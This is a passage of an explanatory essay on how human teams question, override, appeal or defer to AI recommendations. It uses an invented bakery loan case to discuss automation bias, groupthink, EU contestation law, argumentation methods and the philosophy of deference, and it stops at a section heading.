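# Challenging AI recommendations in teams: critique, disagreement, drift and false certainty

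## What it means to challenge a machine's answer

Many organisations now use AI recommendations when making decisions. A bank's model scores a loan application before the credit committee meets, or hospital software marks a suspicious patch on a scan before the doctors confer. People still make the decision, and their employer usually counts on them to catch the software's mistakes. Whether they can do so depends on the recommendation's contestability, which is people's ability to question it, obtain what they need to test it, and get it changed if it is wrong. Challenges can also introduce mistakes, because people sometimes dispute a correct recommendation.

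In an invented example, three members of a small lender's credit committee are considering a baker's application for £60,000 to buy a second oven. An AI model recommends declining it, with an estimated 71% chance of repayment against the lender's minimum of 80%. The screen lists the inputs that weighed most as thin cash reserves, a short trading history and a court judgment for an unpaid debt. One member knows the baker and finds the judgment odd. Another has seen a signed contract to supply bread to eleven schools, which the model has no field for. The third wants to finish the other fourteen files before lunch.

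### Explaining, overriding, appealing and contesting

The list of inputs on the screen is an explanation. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a paper on regulating public-sector AI, defines explainability as providing information about a system's logic, core parameters and purposes. It treats contestability separately, as the ability of operators, affected people and third parties to challenge the result. One popular form of explanation is the counterfactual, which describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. For example, the baker would have got the loan with another £8,000 in reserves. This is much less useful to a baker who thinks the refusal was a mistake than to one who accepts it and wants to do better next year. The philosophers Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call the forward-looking use "recourse" and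 keep "contestability" for attempts to change a decision already made.

The committee could also approve the loan anyway. That would be an override, a person's decision to act against the machine's recommendation, and it needs no argument. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists the power to override among the EU AI Act's requirements for human oversight, along with the ability to interpret outputs and to stay alert to over-reliance. But an override doesn't fix the cause of a bad recommendation. If the court judgment belongs to another business, the wrong record stays on file and counts against the baker's next application too.

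If the committee declines, the baker may appeal, which means asking somebody else to reconsider the decision. According to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), people accept decisions when they can get an impartial reconsideration on a defined timetable, followed by an explanation and a remedy. The paper suggests that a private firm have a structurally separate appeal unit, with an ombudsman, tribunal or regulator above it. An appeal can succeed without anyone learning why the model scored the baker as it did, since the second panel may just weigh the file differently.

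Contesting the recommendation means challenging the reasoning behind it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that explanations help less with this than their advocates have hoped. If the explanation showed the baker's score rising with the size of the loan requested, that absurd result would show that the model goes wrong somewhere among cases similar to the baker's, but not that it is wrong about the baker.

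Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that do bear on the individual decision. One is evidence that the data were wrong, such as a court record that belongs to a different person of the same name. If correcting the record reverses the output, a lender that trusts its own model no longer has a reason to refuse the loan. Another is relevant evidence that the model never received. Their example is a student accused of cheating who produces drafts and a version history. The baker's school contract would also count, though the committee would have to judge how much it improves the odds of repayment.

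The remaining kind is predictive multiplicity, in which equally well-supported models disagree about the same case. A lender could train a hundred models by the same procedure, all equally well supported by the data. Say sixty decline the baker and forty approve. Whichever answer the baker's data warrant, at least forty of the models are wrong. The lender's own model is in effect one draw from that hundred, so the chance that its answer is wrong is at least about 40%, unless the lender has good reason to think its model is better than the rest.

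How much evidence a challenger needs depends on what they are asking for. Huang and Grote separate a triggering standard, which information must meet to start a review, from an overturn standard, which it must meet to reverse the decision. The committee member's remark that the judgment looks odd might be enough to start a review, while an extract from the court register naming another business could be enough to reverse the decision.

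Their account assumes a fully automated decision, and they acknowledge that a human decision-maker complicates it. People can misuse a sound recommendation or correct a poor one, so the baker would need to know how the committee interpreted the score as well as how the model produced it. The law has a similar gap. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation grants a right to contest, but only against decisions that rest solely on automated processing. As Freiesleben and colleagues note, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that "decision" has a broad meaning in credit scoring, so a lender cannot assume that involving a committee puts its decisions outside Article 22.

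### One party advises, another decides

Psychologists have a standard way of studying advice, the judge–advisor set-up. The advisor offers an opinion. The judge, who has nothing to do with courts here, may use it or ignore it and alone makes the final decision. In a typical experiment the judge gives an answer, sees the advice, and then answers again. Researchers can then compute the weight the judge gave the advice:

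weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a loan officer puts a baker's chance of repayment at 90%, sees a model's estimate of 71%, and settles on 85%. The officer has moved 5 of the 19 points toward the model's estimate, giving the advice a weight of about 0.26. A weight of 0 would mean ignoring the advice, and 1 would mean adopting it fully. Experiments of this sort, most of them with human advisors, have found that people tend to give advice too little weight on easy tasks and too much on hard ones. One proposed explanation for the underweighting is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the advisor's.

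An AI system on a committee's screen is an advisor in this sense, and the committee is the judge, though its members also influence each other. This set-up makes two opposite mistakes visible. Over-reliance is following the machine when it is wrong, especially when the judge would have been right alone. Under-reliance is rejecting the machine when it is right and the judge is wrong.

### Two errors in a hundred cases

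An invented example shows how the two errors add up. A loan officer and an AI system each judge the same 100 applications, yes or no. The officer alone gets 75 right and the AI gets 85. The officer then sees the AI's answers and makes the final decisions, but never changes an answer they agreed on.

| Who is right at first | Cases | What the officer does | Final decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|
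| Both | 66 | Keeps the shared answer | 66 |
| Only the AI | 19 | Rejects the AI in 5 | 14 |
| Only the officer | 9 | Follows the AI in 6 | 3 |
| Neither | 6 | Keeps the shared answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 83 |

Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would get 94 right. The officer gets 83, which is better than working alone but worse than copying the AI every time, which would get 85. The officer loses six cases to over-reliance and five to under-reliance. Researchers use the term complementarity when a person and a machine together are more accurate than either alone. To reach it, the officer would need three more correct answers, which means making at most eight of these errors instead of 11.

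Another way to calculate the final score is to start with the AI's 85, add one for each correct override and subtract one for each wrong one. The officer overrode the AI eight times, correctly in three cases and wrongly in five, so the score is 85 + 3 − 5 = 83. Overrides therefore raise the score only if more than half of them are right, which is hard to achieve when the AI is right in 19 of the 28 disagreements. An officer who tossed a coin over each disagreement would score 80 on average.

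Now suppose the lender, worried about over-reliance, warns the officer to be more sceptical. The officer follows the AI in only three of the nine cases where it is wrong, half as many as before, but also rejects it in ten of the 19 where it is right. The score drops to 81. A warning that only makes people more suspicious reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the officer has to get better at telling which recommendations are bad, and contestable data and reasons could help with that.

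The example treats every mistake as equally costly, but a lender may lose far more on a bad loan than it forgoes by refusing a good one. It also provides no way to catch the six cases in which both are wrong, because no disagreement draws attention to them. Agreement is less reassuring when the two relied on the same evidence.

The committee can rely on the 71% on its screen only if about 71 in every 100 applicants with that score go on to repay. Calibration is this match between stated confidence and accuracy. People can be well or badly calibrated too. The officer is well calibrated if they are right in 83 cases out of 100 and feel about 83% sure. False certainty is confidence that rises without a matching rise in accuracy, as when a fluent explanation from the AI makes the officer feel 95% sure but their accuracy stays at 83%. It discourages challenge, since few people reopen a file they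 feel sure about.

### Automation bias and the ironies of automation

The study of over-reliance began largely in aviation. As computers took over navigation and fault detection, researchers noticed pilots making mistakes that seemed to come from relying on the computers. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of highly automated aircraft in flight scenarios. They applied the term automation bias to the errors people make when they rely on a machine's prompts instead of searching carefully themselves. People with this bias tend to favour a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it. They make omission errors when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors when they follow a wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

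In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka measured how often people miss events that a computer aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong instructions. Eighty students played a simplified flying game containing 100 events that called for a response, and half of them had a computer aid that prompted them. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. Skitka had told the students that the aid could err but their gauges never did. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although a glance at an instrument would have exposed each one. They were not especially trusting of the aid, guessing on average that it caught about 81% of events when it actually caught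 94%.

The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses compared with 83.68 for those without it. They got about eleven more events right when the aid was correct and about six fewer when it was silent or wrong. A manager who saw only the errors would want to remove the aid, which would have made the results worse. These were undergraduates doing a laboratory task, so the exact rates may not carry over to professionals, but the pattern is the same as in the loan officer's hundred cases. In a second experiment, Skitka added another crew member, and pairs made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone.

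Lisanne Bainbridge had raised a related worry about industrial control rooms more than a decade earlier. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she observed that designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are hard. The operator must watch a system that almost never fails, but experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a nearly uneventful display for much more than half an hour. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. When the system does fail, the operator must take over with skills that have weakened from lack of use.

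That account of lost skill is an early description of drift, which is a gradual, unnoticed change in people's judgment, their standard of checking, or the AI system itself. The credit committee would be drifting if its members opened the accounts behind every recommendation in January but behind only one in ten by June, without anyone deciding on the change. Mitchell and colleagues argue that Bainbridge's irony now applies to AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves and whose users tire of approving one request after another. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes how a user may keep reviewing and approving an agent's work while looking only superficially at the details that need judgment.

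Bainbridge's paper also describes a problem with asking people to challenge a computer. A company installs the computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". An operator who disagrees with the computer needs to trace back through its steps to find where the disagreement starts, and can do so only if the computer uses methods, and works at a speed, that a person can follow. Bainbridge accepted that this might mean a technically less efficient computer. Checking also adds work. Bainbridge cited a study in which operators performed worse with computer help because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

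### Groupthink

A committee can also go wrong through groupthink, which does not depend on machines. Its members slide into agreement because they value consensus above testing the options. The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the term in 1971. He held that small, close-knit groups keep up their team spirit by developing "shared illusions and related norms that interfere with critical thinking". He supported the theory with four American foreign-policy disasters, including the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War, and used two other cases to illustrate how a group could avoid groupthink.

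The main objection to groupthink theory concerns that evidence. An author who starts from a known disaster and looks back for signs of conformity will probably find some, but can't easily tell how often equally close-knit groups decided well. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, says the theory has lasted partly because of such "retrospective sensemaking". Documents declassified since Janis wrote also suggest that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson judged their options mainly by the political damage they might suffer, and that the wish to keep the group together mattered less than Janis had supposed.

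Experiments have not supported the full theory of groupthink. Aldag reports that when Won-Woo Park tested 23 of its predictions in 2000, two held up and seven results were significant in the opposite direction. In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues wrote that earlier experiments gave "only weak support", though their own experiments produced poor group decisions by combining cohesion with a threat to members' self-esteem. Esser's 1998 review, *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, is more favorable and credits the idea with prompting useful research.

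Aldag does not object to people using "groupthink" just to mean seeking agreement too much, a danger that psychologists had documented well before Janis. In the 1930s Richard Schanck described pluralistic ignorance, in which each member who disagrees with the favoured option believes that nobody else does, and so keeps quiet. On the credit committee, two people could each doubt the recommendation to refuse the baker and vote for it anyway.

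## The case for building challenge into every AI-supported decision

Some philosophers, lawyers and designers believe every decision made with an AI system's help should come with a way to challenge it, whether or not anyone suspects a mistake. On this view, the baker's lender should have decided who could question the model's recommendations and what information they would get before the model scored its first application. One argument for this is about knowledge, and another is about the rights of the people affected.

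### Why an untested answer deserves less confidence

The classic argument that knowledge depends on challenge comes from John Stuart Mill's attack on censorship in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that a silenced opinion may be wholly or partly true. Even if it is false, people who never hear their own view disputed forget the grounds for it and hold it as "a dead dogma, not a living truth". He also thought people are justified in acting on an opinion only if others have been free to disprove it and have failed. A committee that accepts an AI's figure of 71% without discussion may be right, but its members could not explain why.

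The philosopher of science Helen Longino made criticism a condition of objectivity in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990). Data support a hypothesis only together with background assumptions, and researchers struggle to notice an assumption that everyone around them shares. Someone who starts from different assumptions may spot it at once. Longino therefore treated objectivity as a property of communities. A community is more objective the better it meets four conditions: recognised places for criticism, shared standards that critics can appeal to, members who change their minds in response to criticism, and enough equality that a junior member's objection is considered.

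A credit model has background assumptions too. It treats a court record under the baker's name as the baker's own, and past accounts as a guide to future income. The committee member who has seen the school contract can tell that the second assumption is unreliable here. That knowledge helps only if the meeting includes time to raise it and the lender's rules allow it to change the result.

The lender's tests on thousands of past loans measure how often the model is right, but they do not reveal that this particular judgment belongs to another business. This limits a sceptic's reply that those tests are harder than any three people could give the model in a morning. The sceptic has a stronger case about how often people should object. Extra scepticism made the loan officer's results worse, and neither Mill nor Longino showed that an extra objection improves the average decision. Their arguments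 support keeping challenge possible in every decision much better than they support requiring someone to object each time.

In *Shaping Our Tools*, Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli (2019) argue that rules built around contestability would keep professionals more actively engaged with clinical decision-support software than present laws and professional standards do. If they are right, contestability would also slow the loss of skill that worried Bainbridge.

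### What the lender owes the baker

Even someone who doubts that objections improve accuracy could think the baker should be able to object. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020), in *Contestable Black Boxes*, call contesting a consequential decision a well-established democratic right. People had this right long before computers, through court appeals and complaints to public offices. Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui (2025), in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, trace the right to contest AI to these older procedures. They note that most writers value it as a means to justice and autonomy, though some consider it valuable in itself.

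This argument does not depend on the model's error rate. A model that is right about 95 applicants in 100 is wrong about five, and each of those five suffers the consequences while the lender sees a good average. A better model would wrong fewer people, but each of them would have just as strong a claim to a hearing. Hirsbrunner and colleagues add that the burden of proof should fall on the organisation using the system. Otherwise the baker, who has never seen the model, would have to prove that it was faulty.

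The rights argument does not cover mistaken approvals, however, because applicants contest refusals but rarely appeal against a loan they should not have received. If the model is too generous to some borrowers, the lender will find out only from its own staff or when those borrowers default. The case for catching these errors therefore rests on the argument about knowledge.

### Contestable by design

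Marco Almada's *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019) starts from the weaknesses of a right to human intervention on its own. It is unclear whether the right covers only decisions made with no human involvement or also those that automated processing effectively shapes. People may also lack the information to use it, and the human who steps in may introduce new biases. Almada proposes contestability by design, which makes ways to contest decisions a requirement at each stage of a system's life. Small traders could then have told the lender during development that its form had no field for signed contracts, and adding one would have spared the baker an appeal.

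Hirsbrunner and colleagues describe a model by Lyons and colleagues for what should happen after a decision. The organisation tells the person about the decision and the option to contest it, explains the decision, and provides a way to start a review. Its policy must already specify what people can contest, who can contest it, who is accountable and what kind of review follows.

The contestable AI by design framework combines measures taken before and after a decision. Hirsbrunner and colleagues consider it the most systematic framework of its kind. It lists five system features, and the right-hand column below shows how they apply to the baker's lender.

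| Feature | Example at the lender |
|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour | A second, independent model scores each application, and a disagreement sends the file to a person |
| Interactive control over automated decisions | Committee members can correct an input, add the school contract or override the score |
| Explanations of system behaviour | The lender keeps the inputs and model version on record, and can tell the baker why it considers the refusal justified |
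| Human review and intervention requests | The baker can put a case to someone with the authority to change the decision |
| Tools for scrutiny by subjects or third parties | A small-business association can inspect the model's error rates and how the lender built it |

The framework adds six practices. Before building anything, developers work out whom the system could harm and may make contestability a condition of accepting the finished product. They invite people with conflicting interests to dispute the choices of data and model (an "agonistic" approach). They check quality during development and again after release, when they treat appeals and overrides as evidence of faults. They train users in the system's limits. Outside bodies inspect the whole arrangement.

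The framework is based on a small set of academic papers, many of which recommended measures without testing them. It lists plausible measures but doesn't estimate how many bad decisions each would catch. But it does recommend comparing human reviewers' decisions with the fully automated ones, in case the reviewers make results worse.

### Finding the weight to dispute

The list of inputs on the committee's screen shows the baker what counted but is little help in deciding what to argue about. Researchers in computational argumentation represent an output as the result of weighted arguments for and against it. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) shows how an objector can find the weights that most affect the output.

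Their graph has five parts:

- a set of arguments
- a set of attack links, each running from one argument to another that it counts against
- a set of support links, each running from one argument to another that it counts in favour of
- a base score from 0 to 1 for each argument, which expresses how credible it is before the others have had any effect
- a weight from 0 to 1 for each link, which expresses how relevant the first argument is to the second

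The method uses these to calculate a strength for every argument, also between 0 and 1. The output that people may want to contest is the strength of one argument, called the topic argument.

Yin and colleagues study several update rules. In the one known as DF-QuAD, every argument starts with its base score as its strength. The contribution of an attacker or supporter is then its own strength multiplied by the weight of its link. If the attackers contribute a₁, a₂ and so on, and the supporters s₁, s₂ and so on, then

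balance = (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)… − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

An argument with no attackers gets 1 in place of the first product, and one with no supporters gets 1 in place of the second. The balance then moves the strength up or down from the base score:

- if the balance is negative, strength = base score × (1 + balance)
- otherwise, strength = base score + (1 − base score) × balance

Attackers lower an argument's strength towards 0 and supporters raise it towards 1. The computer repeats the calculation until the strengths stop changing. If the graph has no loops, one pass is enough, starting with the arguments that no other argument attacks or supports.

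Suppose the lender used such a graph, with invented numbers. The topic argument is "the baker will repay", with a base score of 0.5, and the lender approves loans at a strength of 0.5 or more. The strengths are not probabilities, so they can't be compared with the 71% in the earlier example.

| Argument | Link to the topic | Base score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The baker has a court judgment for an unpaid debt | Attack | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
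| Cash reserves are thin | Attack | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Eleven schools have signed a supply contract | Support | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The balance is (1 − 0.60)(1 − 0.20) − (1 − 0.40) = 0.32 − 0.60 = −0.28. The topic's strength is 0.5 × (1 − 0.28) = 0.36, so the lender declines.

To find the weight most worth disputing, Yin and colleagues slightly increase each weight in turn, recalculate the output, and divide the change in the output by the change in the weight. In this example the result is +0.40 for the school contract, −0.32 for the court judgment and −0.10 for the cash reserves. The baker should look first at the contract, whose weight affects the output most. Raising that weight from 0.50 to 0.85 would bring the output to exactly 0.5, as would cutting the judgment's weight from 0.75 to about 0.31. Arguing about the cash reserves is pointless, because even a weight of zero would raise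 the output only to 0.40.

The baker might instead dispute the facts by adding a fourth argument, "the judgment names another business", which attacks the court judgment with a base score of 0.9 and a weight of 1. The judgment's strength falls from 0.8 to 0.08, its contribution to the topic falls to 0.06, and the output rises to about 0.58. The lender would now approve the loan, even though no one changed the original weights. Yin and colleagues cite earlier work on checking factual claims with language models, in which people can contest a result by adding arguments like this or by changing base scores.

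Their algorithm reaches a chosen output automatically by adjusting all the weights a little at a time, each in proportion to its effect. They tested it on randomly generated graphs of 10 to 100 arguments, and it reached the target every time, in under 1.5 seconds on average. On denser graphs built to resemble neural networks, the slowest average was 12.5 seconds. Each target was halfway between the lowest and highest possible outputs, so it was always attainable. The tests involved no people.

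Reaching a target also doesn't make the decision right. Someone could give the baker any strength from 0.05 to 0.90 by choosing the weights. The method identifies what would have to change for the loan to be approved, but people still have to argue about whether it should be. The method also needs arguments that people can understand. Yin and colleagues note that some neural networks can be converted into graphs of this kind, with neurons as the arguments, but a neuron isn't a written claim that a baker could dispute.

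### A practice as well as a design

A lender could install all of this and still find that nobody objects to anything. Hirsbrunner and colleagues criticise the design literature on these grounds. They treat contestation as a social practice, one that people sustain through shared know-how, rules about what counts as doing it properly, and common aims and feelings. A committee member has to know how to question a score, expect colleagues to accept the question as legitimate, and care enough to ask it, and an override button provides none of these conditions. The researchers call for a "contestation culture", which they expect to take a long time to build and considerable resources to maintain.

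They also think designers consider too narrow a range of outcomes. A designer wants contestation to improve the system and would count abandoning the project as a failure, but someone who believes no machine should judge a person's character may want it abandoned. The time to raise such an objection is before the lender buys the model, yet Hirsbrunner and colleagues report that buyers often lack the expertise to examine a product and that vendors limit what they disclose. Frameworks organised around the life of one system tend to miss the purchasing stage.

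Official channels can also miss informal criticism. Hirsbrunner and colleagues compare this criticism with whistleblowing, where an organisation may set rules for who can complain, about what and to whom, but employees also speak up without permission. For example, a clerk might mention over coffee that three refusals this month involved the same court record. That pattern is important, but there is no form for reporting it.

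Their evidence comes mostly from their own part in a German project developing AI for police intelligence. Ethicists and legal scholars made up a third of the consortium and attended many of its technical meetings. Their evidence includes no comparison with projects that lacked such critics, and they acknowledge that researchers have rarely observed how people contest systems already in use. The size of any benefit from a contestation culture is therefore unknown. Their criticism also does not refute the case for design features, because even a determined critic cannot mount an effective challenge if the lender has kept no record of the model's inputs.

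### What EU law lets people contest

Suppose the baker had applied to a lender in the EU as an individual, not through a company, and the refusal was solely automated. If the lender relied on a contract or on consent to automate the decision, Article 22(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would entitle the baker to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that contesting must amount to more than getting a human to intervene or registering a general objection. Otherwise the right to contest would add nothing to the other two rights.

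Whether a person's involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 depends on what that person does. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), recommends examining the person's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. A committee that clears fourteen files in ten minutes would show little diligence.

To contest a decision, the baker needs to know how the lender reached it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data, concise and clear enough to help them contest the decision. Handing over a complex formula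 would not be enough. If a firm claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests.

The Court added that a counterfactual explanation, which shows how far different personal data would have changed the result, might be enough. The part of the ruling about which data the firm used and how would help the baker more, because that information could expose the wrong court record.

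The EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make with an AI system's help. Article 86 applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including assessments of a person's creditworthiness. A person who considers that a significant decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation using the system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Hirsbrunner and colleagues treat this as extending the right to contest to partly automated decisions. However, Article 86 grants only a right to an explanation, so someone refused credit would still need another legal route to get the refusal reversed.

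Article 14 sets the Act's requirements for human oversight, such as the power to override. The developer must build a high-risk system so that the people supervising it can meet these requirements and stop the system. Critics say this kind of oversight gives false comfort. It gives the baker no entitlement and does not oblige the committee to listen to the member who finds the court judgment odd.

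In July 2026 the EU postponed part of the Act. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. According to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. The amendments also weakened a duty to make sure that staff understand AI, so organisations now only have to take measures that support such understanding.

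| Provision | Who can use it | What it provides | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | A person subject to a solely automated decision with significant effects | Human intervention, a chance to give their view, and a right to contest | May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h), as interpreted in C-203/22 | The same person | An explanation of how the firm used their data | May 2018 |
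| AI Act, Article 14 | People supervising a high-risk system | The means to understand, disregard, reverse or stop it | December 2027 for Annex III systems, August 2028 for regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person significantly affected by a decision based on an Annex III system | An explanation from the organisation using the system | August 2026, with some doubt |

The doubt about Article 86 comes from how the EU drafted the delay. Article 113 of the amended Act postpones three sections of Chapter III, which contain Article 14 and the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to have kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and a lender could argue that no credit model counts as one until December 2027, so a baker refused a loan today would be safer relying on the GDPR.

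### When few people appeal

These rights do little for people who never use them, and there is limited evidence on how many do. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) cites a survey by Myers West of social media users, 245 of whom had chosen not to appeal. Some did not know how to, and some did not expect a reply. The survey does not show how often refused borrowers appeal, but both obstacles could easily exist at a bank. People with little time, money or confidence probably face more such obstacles, in which case appeals would mostly help those who already cope best.

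Supporters of contestability can answer that an organisation can remove both obstacles by telling people they can appeal when it announces the decision, and by replying to those who do. It can also let a union or consumer group bring a challenge on behalf of many people. One person's appeal can also help people who never appeal. Suppose a fault in matching names to court records has led the lender to refuse 200 applicants wrongly, and only 2% of them appeal. If the lender corrects only the appellants' files, it helps four people. If it treats the first appeal as a sign of a fault and rechecks every file with a matched record, it can help all 200. The protection a rarely used right gives therefore depends heavily on what the organisation does with the few challenges it receives.

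Too many reviews would also be a problem. Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's magazine, published a warning that human review of algorithmic decisions could be too much work for a team. Huang and Grote's separate standards for starting a review and for overturning a decision are one way to limit this work, since a lender could settle some doubts by quickly checking the record, without reconvening the committee.

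## The case for deferring to the more accurate machine

The loan officer in the earlier example got 83 cases out of 100 right with the AI's help, while the AI alone would have got 85. A lender that cared only about accuracy would have used the AI's answers and given the officer other work. Defenders of deference think the same is normally true wherever a machine has the better record. They support this view with a philosophical argument and about seventy years of evidence, and the evidence is harder to rebut.

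### An authority's answer in place of one's own reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the argument for practical authorities such as governments. Raz argued that following an authority makes sense when people do what they have reason to do more reliably by obeying than by judging for themselves. They get this benefit only if they let the orders replace their own assessment, because someone who obeys only the orders they already agree with acts as they would have without the authority. Linda Zagzebski extended the argument to belief in 2012. Zagzebski held that when an authority on a subject believes something, that fact should replace one's own reasons on the question. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, calls this view preemptionism and argues against it.

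An epistemic authority is someone better placed than the person consulting them to find out the truth about some subject. Jäger adds that the gap must be substantial, so someone who is right 80% of the time would not normally be an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. Authority can also lapse. A doctor who prescribed 4,000 pills a day, for example, would lose it. Patients can notice without medical training that other doctors disagree or that the advice contradicts itself.

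*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies the debate to AI systems and gives the main argument for preemptionism, which is based on track records. If an authority is reliably more accurate than you, any compromise between its view and yours risks lowering your accuracy. The loan officer, who was wrong in most disagreements with the AI, lost accuracy this way.

### Keeping the other reasons

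The main rival to preemptionism is the total evidence view, which treats an authority's opinion as one weighty reason among others. Under preemptionism, the committee would replace all its reasons with the model's output and refuse the baker's loan, because the estimated 71% chance of repayment is below the lender's 80% minimum. On the total evidence view, the committee could also consider the baker's contract. Suppose that, among applicants with the same score, those who repay are twice as likely to hold such a contract as those who default. The contract then doubles the odds of repayment from about 2.4 to 1 (71 to 29) to about 4.9 to 1, a probability of 83%, which is above the lender's minimum.

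The calculation depends on that factor of two, which the committee would have to estimate. Any estimate above about 1.6 would be enough for approval, and a member who likes the baker could easily persuade the others to accept 1.7.

Lange has further objections to preemptionism about AI. A system's success may lead users to assume that it has already taken their own reasons into account. The system may also not show the hesitation and slips that reveal when a human expert is failing. And a doctor who drops their own reasoning for an unexplained output has no grounds for the diagnosis. These objections apply more to a credit-scoring system than to a chatbot, which will give reasons and doubts on request, though these may not reflect how it reached its answer.

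Lange's own rule tells people to defer unless one of four conditions holds:

- the question is outside the area in which developers validated the system
- there are signs of bias or repeated errors
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider

The school contract meets the last condition. Most of the committee's other fourteen files probably meet none, and for those, following the rule means doing the same thing as following preemptionism. The two views therefore differ less in practice than in theory, provided that people apply the exceptions sparingly.

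The AI is right in 85 of 100 cases, but in only 19 (68%) of the 28 where the officer disagrees with it. An officer who knows nothing else about those 28 cases should follow the AI and be 68% confident that it is right. Being 85% confident, because that is the AI's overall accuracy, would be false certainty.

### What peers should do when they disagree

Philosophers have also studied disagreement between people who are equally likely to be right. In David Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each diner's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should become about as confident in the other's answer as in their own. Adam Elga defends a similar rule, partly because people who favoured their own answers could otherwise convince themselves that they were the better judge just by disagreeing many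 times. Thomas Kelly objects that the rule ignores how well each friend reasoned. If one of them did the sum correctly, the prices on the bill still support that answer.

Under the version of Elga's approach for unequal parties, the officer should ask, before opening a file, whether the officer or the AI would probably be right if they disagreed. Here, the answer is the AI. Kelly's approach would let an officer who had reasoned well keep their own judgment, but officers who have reasoned badly often feel just as sure.

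Elga also says that someone who completely trusts an advisor's judgment should believe what the advisor would believe if the advisor had that person's extra evidence. For the committee, this means asking what the model would have estimated if its form had included the school contract. The committee can therefore defer fully to the model's judgment and still use facts the model never received.

### Doctors and diagnostic software

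Medicine has produced most of the work applying these ideas to AI. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, describe two defences of deference. Bjerring and Busch argue that doctors have an epistemic duty to align with a more accurate system, although they worry that doing so would damage patient-centred care. Grote and Berens consider a dermatologist and an AI system that reach different diagnoses with similar confidence. They think it is reasonable for the dermatologist to defer because developers probably trained and validated the system on the opinions of several experts.

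Pozzi and colleagues test such proposals on an invented case. A 75-year-old with a history of bleeding has a small clot in the lung. The software recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient, who is stable and afraid of the drugs after bad experiences with them. Guidelines don't settle the question. Simply deferring to the software would ignore the patient's fears, but overruling it would discard its comparison with similar patients. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that the doctor might instead choose a shorter course of the drug.

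The case works because it concerns treatment, where the right choice depends partly on which risk the patient would rather run, and a record of accurate predictions can't settle that. The argument for deference is strongest when the question is whether the scan shows a clot, because no such middle course is available.

Kempt and Nagel propose calling in a second doctor whenever the first disagrees with the software. Pozzi and colleagues reply that this takes time an emergency may not allow, and that the second doctor may suggest a third treatment. In the loan example, if a second officer picked the right side in 75% of the 28 disagreements, the lender would get 87 cases right, two more than by copying the AI. If the second officer was right in less than 68% of them, copying the AI would be better. Disputed cases tend to be hard, and colleagues with the same training tend to make the same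 mistakes, so the second officer's accuracy could be above or below that threshold.

Another proposal counts a conflict between doctor and software as "meaningful disagreement" only if it wasn't caused by a doctor's slip or a software malfunction, and the doctor can follow how the software reached its diagnosis. The doctor keeps the final say but must give reasons for rejecting the diagnosis, just as when rejecting a colleague's. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues more radically that even very accurate AI systems cannot have genuine expertise. The track-record argument doesn't require expertise, just as people trust a thermometer over their own touch even though it has none.

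### Meehl and the broken leg

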